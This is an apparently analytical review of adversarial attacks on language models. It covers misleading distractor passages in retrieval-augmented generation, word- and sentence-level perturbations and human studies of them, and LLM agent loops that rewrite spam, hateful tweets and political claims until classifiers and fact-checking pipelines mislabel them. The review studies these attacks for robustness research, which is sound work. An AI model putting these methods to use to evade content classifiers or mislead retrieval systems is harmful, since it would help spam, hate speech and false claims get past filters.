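Many current systems search a collection of documents and give the language model the passages they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can add a distractor to such a system by publishing a document that the search will return. Searches also return distractors by accident, such as a report about the right company but the wrong year.

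Researchers now create such passages with language models. *PrismRAG* (2025) prompts a model to change the names, places or times in a passage so that it looks relevant but doesn't answer the question. AddSent's first two steps did much the same with WordNet and a list of false answers. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), altering one document in a set that contained the answer lowered a language model's accuracy across the datasets tested. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports cases where a model answered incorrectly despite also receiving the correct passages, and where moving the most relevant passages to the front did not help. However, *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier findings that the harm from an added passage depends on how it relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents improve the answers.

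*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for judging AddSent today. It includes two misleading statements for each of 959 multiple-choice questions, both pointing to the same wrong answer. For a question about California's minimum wage in 2015, one statement correctly gives the wage for 2016, and the other falsely gives that figure for 2015. The first is compatible with the correct answer, like AddSent's distractors, while the second contradicts it.

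The test covered six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and used only questions that each model could answer without a passage. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models switched to the suggested wrong answer.

| What the model received | True statement about another case | False statement about the right case |
|---|---|---|
| The misleading statement alone | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| The correct statement, then the misleading one | 0.5 | 3.9 |
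| The misleading statement, then the correct one | 1.4 | 38.1 |

AddSent's setting corresponds to the last two rows of the first column, where the model receives both the correct information and a distractor compatible with it. Such distractors more than halved the average F1 of the 2017 models, but here they misled the models in about 1% of cases. False statements still misled the models, especially when they came first. Compatibility therefore matters more than it did in 2017, because if an attack lets some contradictions through, they could account for most of its success.

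The two experiments are too different to compare directly as a measure of progress. Wang, Chu and colleagues did not search for the most damaging distractor, and their models could already answer the questions. Their passages were also single statements that named the year, place or person, whereas a real document may leave the reader to infer it.

Without the correct statement, even a true distractor often misled the models. OLMo-2-13B followed it in 72.8% of cases, and the other five models did so in 16% to 26%. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, the models identified only 62.4% of these statements as not applying to the question. Even when a model had identified the mismatch, it chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable information roughly halved the share of misled answers, to 15.1%, but they mostly declined to answer instead, and the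 share of correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%.

Wang, Chu and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it and did not test larger commercial models. The statements followed the question in the prompt, so the strong effect of order could be due to a statement being first or being closest to the question.

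## Do people notice word-level changes more than sentence-level ones, and which succeed more often?

A distractor that contradicts the passage can mislead people as well as models, so researchers need human readers to check whether an attack has left the correct answer intact. Those readers can also show whether the change is noticeable. Researchers often use "imperceptible" for both an intact answer and an unnoticed change, but the word conflates at least four properties.

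An imperceptible change should preserve the meaning and grammar of the text, read naturally, and not make readers suspect that a computer has altered it. Morris and colleagues give examples of changes that fail the first three criteria. TextFooler changed the meaning when it rewrote a "surprisingly romantic ride" as a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Replacing "A grating, emaciated flick" with "A grates, lanky flick" broke the grammar. "Gargantuan character interaction" is grammatical and means roughly the same as the original "Great character interaction", but it reads unnaturally. Suspicion depends on the setting as well as the wording, and they note that a sentence could pass in a kindergartner's homework but look suspicious in an academic paper.

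A text can fail on some of these counts and still have the same correct answer. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which an attack changed "influenced" to "infected" in a question about which strangers have "influenced your life the most". Annotators still judged that it had the same meaning as a second question about influential strangers, so the correct label stayed the same despite the odd wording.

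Studies with human readers have covered different properties of adversarial text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) covered the most properties, but only for word substitutions. T3 and *Adversarial GLUE*, both led by Boxin Wang, covered both word-level and sentence-level changes but asked readers fewer questions.

| Study | Level of change | Correct answer | Meaning | Grammar | Naturalness | Suspicion |
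|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Word | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Word | No | Yes | By software | No | Yes |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clarity only | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (T3) | Both | Yes | No | No | Only which of two texts is better | No |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Both | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Zinkovich and colleagues | Both | No | One verdict on meaning, grammar and clarity | Same verdict | No | No |

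### T3's human study

In one of two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, Wang and colleagues had 28 workers compare 600 pairs of altered texts. T3(SENT) and T3(WORD) each produced one text in every pair, using the same passage and seed sentence. At least five workers chose the better-quality text in each pair. The majority preferred T3(SENT) in 65.67% of the sentiment pairs and 69.50% of the question-answering pairs.

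In the other experiment, 505 workers did the models' tasks themselves on 100 original and 100 altered texts per task. The table compares their results with BERT's.

| | Original text | T3(SENT) | T3(WORD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on sentiment | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| BERT's accuracy on sentiment | 70.3% | 36.3% | 0.7% |
| People's F1 on questions | 90.99 | 81.78 | 82.90 |
| BERT's exact match on questions | 81.2 | 49.1 | 29.3 |

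T3(SENT) produced better text but was less successful against the model, which Wang and colleagues describe as a trade-off. They attribute the better text to T3(SENT)'s fuller use of the tree codec. But they don't report how many words each version changed, and T3(SENT) may have produced better text because it changed fewer words.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that people notice the altered texts much less than models do, but they never asked anyone whether a text looked altered. Workers' preference for one attack over another doesn't show that they failed to notice the changes. One T3(SENT) output, added to a passage about a coffee company's free advertisement, reads "The company, that had their ad shown for free ad two". A worker might choose it over something worse and still see that it doesn't belong.

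In the sentiment task, the added sentence is an altered copy of another sentence in the review, so a reader may notice the repetition even if the addition is fluent. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by asking people to tell altered reviews from original ones.

The effect on people's answers is also larger than Wang and colleagues suggest. They describe the drop as around 10% for both tasks. That fits the questions, where F1 fell by 9.2 points with T3(SENT) and 8.1 with T3(WORD). They compare this with a drop of around 14% for AddSent. But accuracy on sentiment fell by 13 points, raising people's error rate from 5% to 18%. With 100 reviews in each condition, this drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the added sentences probably changed how a reasonable person would judge the review. People made as many sentiment errors with T3(SENT)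 as with T3(WORD), despite T3(SENT)'s better wording.

Wang and colleagues offer reasons to think that the attack did not cause the drop in workers' scores on the questions. Most of the wrong answers did not match the planted one. Settling ties between workers at random also added noise. When they instead chose the tied answer closest to the correct one, F1 for T3(WORD) rose from 82.90 to 89.17. But this rule uses the correct answer, so it can hardly lower the score, and they don't report applying it to the original passages. They also suggest that the altered passages were harder because they were about 12 tokens longer. Adding an ordinary sentence of the same length would have shown how much of the drop came from length alone.

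### Human tests of word substitution

The way researchers phrase their questions can make word substitutions look better than they are. To evaluate TextFooler, Jin and colleagues took 100 sentences from each of two datasets and had two judges per task rate each altered sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues object that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They instead asked ten workers per example whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of the 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70, both well below 4, the score for agreeing that the meaning was preserved.

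The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural noun, which occurred 294 times in the altered texts and 20 times in the originals.

Morris and colleagues then tested suspicion by asking workers which film reviews in a mixture were original and which were computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They labeled 57.0% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the originals as computer-altered.

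To test whether word substitution could do better, Morris and colleagues used further surveys to set stricter limits. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the embeddings of the old and new words and at least 0.98 between those of the original and altered sentences. They also rejected any text in which LanguageTool found a new error. The table shows TextFooler's results before and after the change. They did not collect ratings on SNLI and MNLI, which are textual entailment datasets.

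| Dataset | Rating for preserved meaning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Workers could now pick out the altered film reviews with only 58.8% accuracy. Word substitution can therefore produce changes that most people accept and many miss, but it seldom finds one that also changes the model's prediction. In one successful case, replacing "Skip the film" with "Skip the films" changed BERT's label from negative to positive.

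Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which 378 people judged texts from nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. All the texts had at most 50 words, and all the altered ones had made the classifier give the wrong label. Each person first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, without being told which were which.

| | Altered | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 71.9% | 88.8% |
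| Suspected of being computer-altered | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Clarity of meaning (1 to 4) | 2.60 | 3.44 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues say that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But people also mislabelled 11% of the original texts, so the alterations account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

People labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which was not significantly below the rate for originals. With BAE and CLARE, an attack that also uses a masked language model, they were right only 55.4% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing between positive and negative. Although people usually labelled TextFooler's texts correctly, they still suspected 61.5% of them. The faster genetic attack raised the least suspicion, at 46.5%, and particle swarm the most, at 68.5%.

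When people suspected a text, they marked the words they thought a computer had changed, and they found 45.3% of the altered words. They were not asked to mark words in texts they had accepted as human writing. If suspected and accepted texts contained similar numbers of changes, people found about 27% of all altered words ($0.60 \times 0.45$).

People were more likely to suspect altered texts whose meaning was less clear. They suspected 86.8% of the texts they rated least clear and 25.5% of those they rated clearest. Texts with more altered words were less clear and aroused more suspicion, but people labelled them correctly about as often as texts with fewer. For most attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across the range from 0 to 40% of words changed, so the overall rates may differ from those of attacks in ordinary use.

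Dyrmishi and colleagues probably misread their results on grammar. They report that people found grammar errors more often in texts they took for human writing than in texts they suspected, and conclude that perceived errors don't explain suspicion. But they had asked people whether each text respected grammar rules, so "no" meant it contained errors. If the columns in their table show the answers to this question, people suspected 73.0% of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they thought grammatical, as one would expect. The same mistake would explain why BERT-Attack's texts seem to have the fewest errors when people read them alone (23.7%) but the most new errors when people compared them with the originals (55.4%).

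Better search algorithms may not make word substitutions look more natural. According to *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who chose the replacement words produced many adversarial examples, but these read no more naturally and preserved the sentiment no better than the best algorithms' examples. The task itself may be hard, because few of the swaps that fool a model also make good English.

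Less evidence exists on whether readers find rewritten sentences suspicious. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018), five evaluators rated how likely it was that a person had written each text, and gave altered and original texts similar ratings. They also labelled both about equally accurately. But the attack combined paraphrased sentences with substituted words, so the result doesn't show the effect of either change alone, and five people are too few to compare with the 378 in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study.

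### Comparing success rates

Most published success rates for word-level and sentence-level attacks come from experiments with different constraints, victim models and query limits. A word-level attack may have to leave 85% of the words unchanged, a rule that almost any paraphrase would break. Sentence-level attacks therefore rely on similarity scores, whose thresholds vary with the encoder. Query limits range from under 100 to several thousand per text.

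Roth and colleagues' comparison avoided some of these problems by giving word-level and sentence-level attacks the same constraints. On financial news, their trained paraphraser succeeded almost as often as the strongest word-level attack, and its texts kept the correct label somewhat more often in a small human check.

AdvGLUE, the benchmark that *Adversarial GLUE* introduced, allows a broader comparison. Wang, Xu and colleagues took texts from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and attacked BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the results in several steps:

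1. They kept an altered text only if it also fooled the two models for which the attack had not crafted it.
2. They discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. For each sentence-level attack, they kept the examples with the highest BERTScore.
3. Five annotators labelled each remaining text. It stayed in the benchmark only if at least four agreed on a label and that label matched the original.

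The annotators had first practised on unaltered texts and had to get at least 85% of them right. The table shows success rates in per cent before and after all the filtering. TextBugger misspells words, for example by changing "foolish" to "fo01ish", and SCPN is the template-based paraphraser described earlier.

| Task | TextBugger | TextFooler | Particle swarm | T3(SENT) | SCPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
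| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.1 → 8.9 | 95.4 → 9.0 | 89.1 → 8.3 | 97.7 → 10.5 | 65.4 → 6.9 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 69.4 → 8.9 | 61.5 → 1.6 | 78.5 → 3.5 | 91.2 → 3.4 | 87.7 → 6.8 |
| RTE (entailment) | 85.9 → 10.0 | 75.7 → 8.1 | 76.7 → 6.2 | 92.4 → 7.1 | 88.5 → 8.3 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 82.5 → 5.9 | 67.0 → 2.9 | 71.9 → 3.9 | 96.4 → 7.6 | 67.4 → 3.9 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 57.9 → 5.9 | 48.6 → 1.7 | 45.9 → 1.5 | 48.2 → 1.5 | 44.4 → 1.5 |

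Before filtering, T3(SENT) had the highest success rate on four of the five tasks. After filtering, it led on two and TextBugger on the other three. Averaged over the tasks, the filtered rates were 7.9% for TextBugger, 6.0% for T3(SENT), 5.5% for SCPN and 4.7% for both TextFooler and particle swarm. Sentence-level attacks thus did slightly better than synonym substitution and worse than misspelling. But differences of one or two points mean little, because the second filter treated word-level and sentence-level attacks differently.

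T3(SENT) was much less successful on Yelp reviews, but the two experiments used it differently. For AdvGLUE, it rewrote a sentence instead of adding one, and Wang, Xu and colleagues set its "scaling const" to 10,000. If this is the constant $c$ in T3's objective, reducing the attack loss by 0.001 would have offset the penalty for moving a distance of 10 in latent space, more than half the maximum length of the root vector. The distance penalty would then have done almost nothing to keep the new sentence close to the old one.

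Most of the generated examples never reached human annotators, so the paper's summary overstates what annotators found when it says that around 90% of the examples change the meaning or mislead annotators. Out of every 100 texts that word-level attacks produced on SST-2, about 62 failed to fool the other models and 16 had too many changed words. Annotators saw the remaining 22 and rejected 12. Across the five tasks, they rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level examples they saw, which is still a high rate for texts that had already passed the limit on changed words.

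Annotators handled misspellings much better than synonyms. On SST-2, they rejected about 22% of the examples from TextBugger, which misspells words, and 63% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Wang, Xu and colleagues don't report rejection rates for sentence-level attacks, but they do report how well annotators agreed before the final selection, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Averaged over the five tasks, kappa was 0.23 for T3(SENT), 0.22 for TextFooler and 0.43 for TextBugger. On unaltered texts, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. The sentence-level texts were therefore about as confusing as those with substituted words.

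### Do automatic checks agree with people?

Human ratings are expensive, so most studies use software to decide whether an altered text is acceptable. Zinkovich and colleagues compared such checks with their own labels for 310 pairs of queries. The best check, the combined filter described earlier, reached an F1 of only 0.749 (precision 0.671, recall 0.847).

The reported recall figures are all consistent with a total of 111 valid pairs, or 36% of the sample. If that total is right, the best check accepted 94 valid pairs and rejected 17, but it also accepted 46 invalid ones. Accepting every pair would have given an F1 of about 0.53. The paper nevertheless describes the result as strong alignment with human judgement.

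Language models were particularly bad at rejecting paraphrases that read like riddles. In one attack, a query for "the sauce" became a description of a component that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. Language models rated this as a valid paraphrase, although it could also describe oil or dressing. Switching to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B and another prompt, while keeping the same filters, raised precision to 0.798, but the check then missed about 40% of the valid paraphrases.

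Grammar checkers also flag fewer altered texts than people do. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, people said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained errors that the originals did not, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) reports better agreement between human ratings and automatic scores. Crowd workers rated 50 successful examples from each attack for paraphrase quality, naturalness and sentiment, and the results were consistent with automatic scores for similarity and readability. This does not contradict Zinkovich and colleagues' finding, because a score can rank attacks correctly on average and still be unreliable for a single text. An attack needs the score to be reliable for every text it submits, and its search may favour texts that the score gets wrong. The same limitation applies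 to S2B2's average similarity scores.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses human ratings to correct the success rate of attacks. Five annotators rated how well each altered text kept its meaning, on a scale of 1 to 4, and a second success rate counts only the texts they accepted. The gap between the two rates shows how much of an attack's apparent success comes from changing the meaning.

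### Which is the harder test of understanding?

People express the same request in different ways, which is one argument for sentence-level attacks and the reason Zinkovich and colleagues give for testing paraphrases. A model that fails on "Gargantuan character interaction" may only be reacting to a phrase that nobody would write, whereas a failure on a fluent rewording suggests that the model depends on particular wording. Changing the syntax also makes familiar patterns less useful to a model that relies on them.

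The filtered texts in AdvGLUE give this argument some support. Six language models of the period, including BERT and RoBERTa, averaged 51.8% accuracy on texts with rewritten syntax, compared with 55.6% on TextFooler's substitutions, 57.4% on misspellings and 60.0% on BERT-Attack's substitutions. The differences are small, and BERT itself did slightly better on rewritten syntax than on TextFooler's substitutions.

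However, a paraphrase can change the meaning in more ways than a word substitution can. A substitution leaves most of the sentence in place, so a checker can concentrate on a few words, but a rewritten sentence may alter a number, a name or the relation between two people. Human annotators can miss such changes too, as one AdvGLUE example shows. The first question in the original pair asked whether someone could learn mixed martial arts at 26, and the second asked the same about 24, so they were not equivalent. A sentence-level attack rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?", and the benchmark counts the model's new answer, "equivalent", as an error. The model was arguably right, since both questions now ask about the same age.

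Loosely constrained word substitution has the same weakness, since the labels for BAE were nearly random. AdvGLUE's annotators also agreed at least as much about T3's rewritten sentences as about TextFooler's substitutions. But word substitution has one practical advantage, because Morris and colleagues found limits under which people on average agreed, or nearly agreed, that the meaning was unchanged. The attack seldom succeeded under those limits. Zinkovich and colleagues' best check for paraphrases still accepted one invalid text for every two valid ones.

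## Do these attacks still work on large language models?

In most of the experiments so far, the victim was a model fine-tuned for a single task. A general language model can do the same task from a written instruction, which is called zero-shot classification. For example, an application can send the model a message with a request to label it as spam or not spam, then convert the written answer into a class. This setup lacks some of what the earlier attacks relied on.

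TextFooler and S2B2 both need class probabilities, which the attacker may no longer see because the application can return only the label. Moraffah and Liu acknowledge that S2B2 does not work on classifiers built from generative models such as GPT and T5. They don't say why, but the attack's loss compares the probabilities of fixed classes, whereas a generative model assigns probabilities to words. An attacker could compare the probabilities of the words that stand for each class, but only if the service reveals them.

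Word-level attacks that need only the model's output labels remain possible. Chen and colleagues tested their chain of such attacks on a language model, but they had fine-tuned the model for each task, so the attacks' success rates may not apply to a model that is only given an instruction.

A prompted model can also give different answers to the same text, because it often picks its words partly at random. An attack that submits many versions and stops at the first wrong label can therefore succeed because of a random error. This may have happened when Rajeev and colleagues tried three distractors on each problem. Experimenters can check for such errors by submitting the original text as often as the attack submits its rewrites.

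The wording of the instruction matters too. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes PromptBench, a benchmark that alters the instruction rather than the text to be classified. An attack's success rate therefore applies to one model with one instruction, and may change when a developer rewrites the instruction.

### Language models that rewrite the input

Attackers can also use language models. PromptAttack, which dates from 2023, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were current, gives a language model fixed instructions for altering a text, such as adding typos, replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptAttack on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B. Its highest success rate on any dataset was 1.15%, even without its limits on how far a text could change.

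Their own attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses several copies of a language model. One explains why the victim assigned its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth scores the new text's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack has access only to the victim's label and runs for up to eight rounds of feedback. A cheaper version, Static Deceptor, leaves out the explanation and the tailored instructions. On GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor costs about 7 cents per text and Static Deceptor about 1.5 cents.

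Sultana and colleagues used 300 messages from one spam dataset and 100 texts from each of the others. Every text belonged to the class an attacker would want to hide. The researchers attacked only the texts the victim model had labelled correctly. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Texts | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama-3-70B, Dynamic | Llama-3-70B, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
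| Spam text messages | 51.5 | 25.3 | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Other spam | 47.4 | 44.1 | 61.3 | 75.4 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8 | 92.0 | 98.9 | 89.7 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| False political claims | 65.5 | 63.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The highest rates are the least convincing, because the rewriting often removed what made the label correct. In one example, a tweet called a woman a "bitch" and rated her from one to ten. The generated instruction was to remove the offensive language, and the new tweet still gave a rating but called her "this person". A classifier that labels the new tweet as not hateful may well be right. In another example, the false claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee became the claim that he supported it, which needs its own fact-check.

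Sultana and colleagues acknowledge these neutralising effects. They also found that the attack sometimes added fictional scenarios to false claims and often replaced the links and phone numbers in spam with placeholders. They suggest that a spammer could put the details back, but the message would then need retesting, since a link may reveal that it is spam. They don't report how many of the successful texts kept their correct label.

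The similarity checks could not prevent this. Llama-3-70B rated pairs of texts on a ten-point scale, but it gave only scores of 1, 2, or 6 and above, so the ratings were almost binary. It also gave high scores to some Static Deceptor outputs that kept only fragments of the original. For hateful tweets rewritten with Llama-3-70B, the average cosine similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder was only 0.10.

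Sultana and colleagues reply that such embedding scores are misleading. For example, a sentence calling a project a complete success and one calling it a complete failure have a cosine similarity of 0.82, while GPT-4o gives the pair the lowest score, 1. Conversely, one spam message told the recipient to call a number for an important announcement, and its rewrite asked them to call about a billing change. The similarity was 0.29, but both messages are plainly spam. The spam results are therefore better evidence than the others that rewriting can fool a prompted model.

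The attack also worked when GPT-4o did the rewriting and Llama-3-70B was the victim, with success rates from 47.8% on spam to 93.1% on hateful tweets. To test transfer, Sultana and colleagues submitted the successful texts to other models without any new search, and between 68% and 100% fooled them. All the hateful tweets did, as would be expected if the rewritten tweets were no longer hateful. The paper calls these other models LLMs, but they were dedicated classifiers. It does not report whether text crafted against GPT-4o also fooled Llama-3-70B, or the reverse.

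### Rewriting claims for fact-checking systems

Applications often combine a language model with other software. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that search for evidence about a political claim and then judge whether the claim is true or false. One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim, and another revises the first agent's instructions after each failure. The attacker sees only the verdict and has up to ten attempts per claim.

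The test used 500 claims. Three of the four victims were modern systems, built on Perplexity's Sonar, Qwen2-VL-72B and GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, Bethany and colleagues ran TextFooler and three other attacks that alter words or characters. These attacks need a classifier's probabilities, so the researchers ran them against a substitute, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and then gave the output to the real system. The success rates appear to count only claims that the system had first judged correctly, and the last column assumes this when estimating the system's accuracy under the full attack. All figures are percentages.

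| Model in the victim system | Accuracy before | Best word or character attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions | Implied accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 86.2 | 1.2 | 14.6 | 20.0 | 69 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.2 | 3.9 | 20.1 | 30.4 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4 | 2.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 | 49 |

The fourth system, ClaimBuster, is older and finds evidence by matching words. The attack's success rate against it was 97.0%, but this figure counts every reply of "not enough information" as an error.

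The gap between rewriting and word substitution is large, but the experiment put the word attacks at a disadvantage. They could not query the target model and were limited to ten queries to a substitute, far fewer than TextFooler normally needs. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge the difference in access but argue that rewriting with fixed instructions still shows the benefit of changing whole sentences. However, that version has the same advantage, because it also submits its rewrites to the real system and keeps the first one that works. Running a label-only word attack directly on the systems would have been a fairer test.

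Every rewrite had to pass two embedding-based similarity checks, a coherence check, and a GPT-4o check that the central claim was unchanged. Three people helped set the similarity thresholds by judging 200 pairs of claims, but nobody rated the successful rewrites, which used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals. Bethany and colleagues treat this as a change of style, but hedging can change whether a claim is true. For example, "The mayor might have closed the school" can be a fair statement even if "The mayor closed the school" is false.

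The other common changes are less likely to affect the correct answer. Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, and their readability scores fell from a level suited to about a 13-year-old to one suited to a university student. Bethany and colleagues suggest that complex wording makes the claim harder to compare with simply worded evidence, but they did not test each kind of change separately.

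The results come from a single run. The victim systems use live searches and language models, so their verdicts may vary even for the same claim. About 85% of the claims in the dataset are false, so a system that labeled every claim false would have been about as accurate as the best of the three victims. Some correct verdicts may therefore have been unstable even before the attack.

### Current scores on AdvGLUE and its successor

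Benchmarks of ready-made adversarial text allow a broader comparison of models. *aiXamine* (2025), an early paper on the testing platform of the same name, describes a set of 576 prompts from AdvGLUE. AdvGLUE++, from 2023, adds text crafted against newer models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) lists TextBugger, TextFooler and the particle swarm attack among the attacks used to create it.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) has the newest scores, from August 2026, and reports accuracy on five tasks from each benchmark. The averages below are calculated from those task scores. Of the two entailment tasks, MNLI has three possible answers and RTE has two.

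| Model | AdvGLUE, average | AdvGLUE++, average | AdvGLUE++, MNLI | AdvGLUE++, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4 | 80.2 | 60.5 | 32.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.2 | 64.0 | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 | 35.8 | 46.7 |
| Random guessing | 46.7 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

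Current models do better on AdvGLUE than the 2021 models, which averaged between 52% and 60% on the kinds of attack compared earlier. But the AdvGLUE texts are transfer attacks, crafted against BERT and RoBERTa rather than the newer models. They have also been public for years, so some may be in the newer models' training data. An attack aimed directly at Gemini 3 could lower its score far below the 85% it gets on AdvGLUE.

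The AdvGLUE++ scores are low enough to raise doubts about the benchmark. On RTE, the six models in the table scored 88% to 96% on AdvGLUE but only 46% to 58% on AdvGLUE++. The two benchmarks share some attacks, and human annotators had checked the AdvGLUE texts. Text crafted against newer victim models may be much harder, but many of the altered texts may also have the wrong label. Annotators rejected more than half of the word-level examples they saw for AdvGLUE. If AdvGLUE++ contains many examples like the rejected ones, a model that understands them correctly will lose points.

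The scores also don't show how much the attacks reduced accuracy, because Deniz and colleagues report no results on the original texts. They call AdvGLUE the clean condition, but it is adversarial too. *Decomposed Trust* defines a better measure, the accuracy on the original texts minus the accuracy on their altered versions. Without it, a model that misunderstands the instruction looks the same as one fooled by the attack.

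This matters for one of Deniz and colleagues' main findings. They report that training a small model to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 lowered the small model's adversarial robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6, and they attribute the drop to brittle decision boundaries. But random guessing would score about 47, and an attack crafted against other models is unlikely to make a model wrong 97% of the time. The model may have failed to answer in the required form. Testing it on unaltered texts would have shown whether this happened.

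With 576 AdvGLUE prompts across five tasks, a score of 80% on one task has a standard error of nearly four points, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Deniz and colleagues don't report results for word-level and sentence-level attacks separately, so we can't tell from their scores which kind current models handle better.

### Does size help?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger language models are harder to fool, as one might expect if they understood text better. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of different sizes as classifiers, then attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to the end of each text. One of the attacks, GCG, uses gradients to find promising changes to single tokens and keeps the best. This is much like the search for universal triggers, except that GCG finds a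 separate string for each text.

Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam, however, the success rate rose as models grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Size made no clear difference on judging which of two words is longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to attack on film reviews and on judging which of two replies is more harmless, but not on spam.

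Howe and colleagues avoided two common problems by counting only texts that the model had first classified correctly and by taking care that the added tokens did not change the correct answer. The design of two tasks guaranteed that the answer stayed the same, and they checked samples from the other tasks by hand. But the added strings were gibberish or close to it, and the models attacked were fine-tuned classifiers, so the results may not carry over to fluent rewrites or prompted models. The attacks also became steadily more successful with more computing, so a large model that withstands a short search may still fail against a longer one.

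In Deniz and colleagues' results for prompted models, model size has a similarly weak effect. Averaged over AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, Qwen3.5 scored 65.1 with 4 billion parameters, 66.1 with 9 billion, 69.8 with 27 billion and 69.2 with 122 billion. OpenAI's open models scored 65.9 with 20 billion parameters and 66.3 with 120 billion. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-5. Training appears to matter at least as much as size.

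Newer models may also cope well with untargeted word changes. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which BERT replaced words in legal questions without feedback from the victim model. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did relatively well, especially on multiple-choice questions. But this is weak evidence of how it would handle a search for the replacements most likely to cause an error.

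### Has the rewriting model replaced the codec?

For an attacker who sees only labels, a language model is much easier to use than a codec. Sooksatra and colleagues found that training a codec for one collection took a long time, and they had to try several step sizes before the altered texts looked like the originals. A general language model can rewrite spam, tweets or political claims without further training. Bethany and colleagues' attack used at most ten queries per claim, while S2B2 used up to 1,000.

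The language model probably writes better text too, although codecs had the advantage before such models were available. On IMDB, S2B2's texts had an average perplexity of 98.6, compared with at least 116 for the attacks based on older paraphrase generators, and S2B2 added fewer grammatical errors. The perplexity of Bethany and colleagues' successful rewrites averaged between 73 and 111, depending on the victim model, compared with 207 for the original claims. These results come from separate studies of different texts, so they can't be used to rank the two methods.

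An attacker who uses a language model instead of a codec gives up control over the size of a change. With a codec, the attacker can halve a movement in latent space or raise the penalty on changes in meaning. With a language model, the attacker can only ask for text closer to the original and check afterwards whether the output is closer. When Sultana and colleagues raised the required similarity score from 5 to 7 for GPT-4o, the success rate on spam messages rose from 48.5% to 51.5%. A stricter limit should not make an attack more successful, so the increase is probably due to random variation in the model's output.

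This loss may not matter much in practice, because distance in latent space is an unreliable guide to meaning. The distance is more useful for research. Zhao and colleagues could use it to compare the robustness of different models, but a language model's rewrites have no comparable scale.

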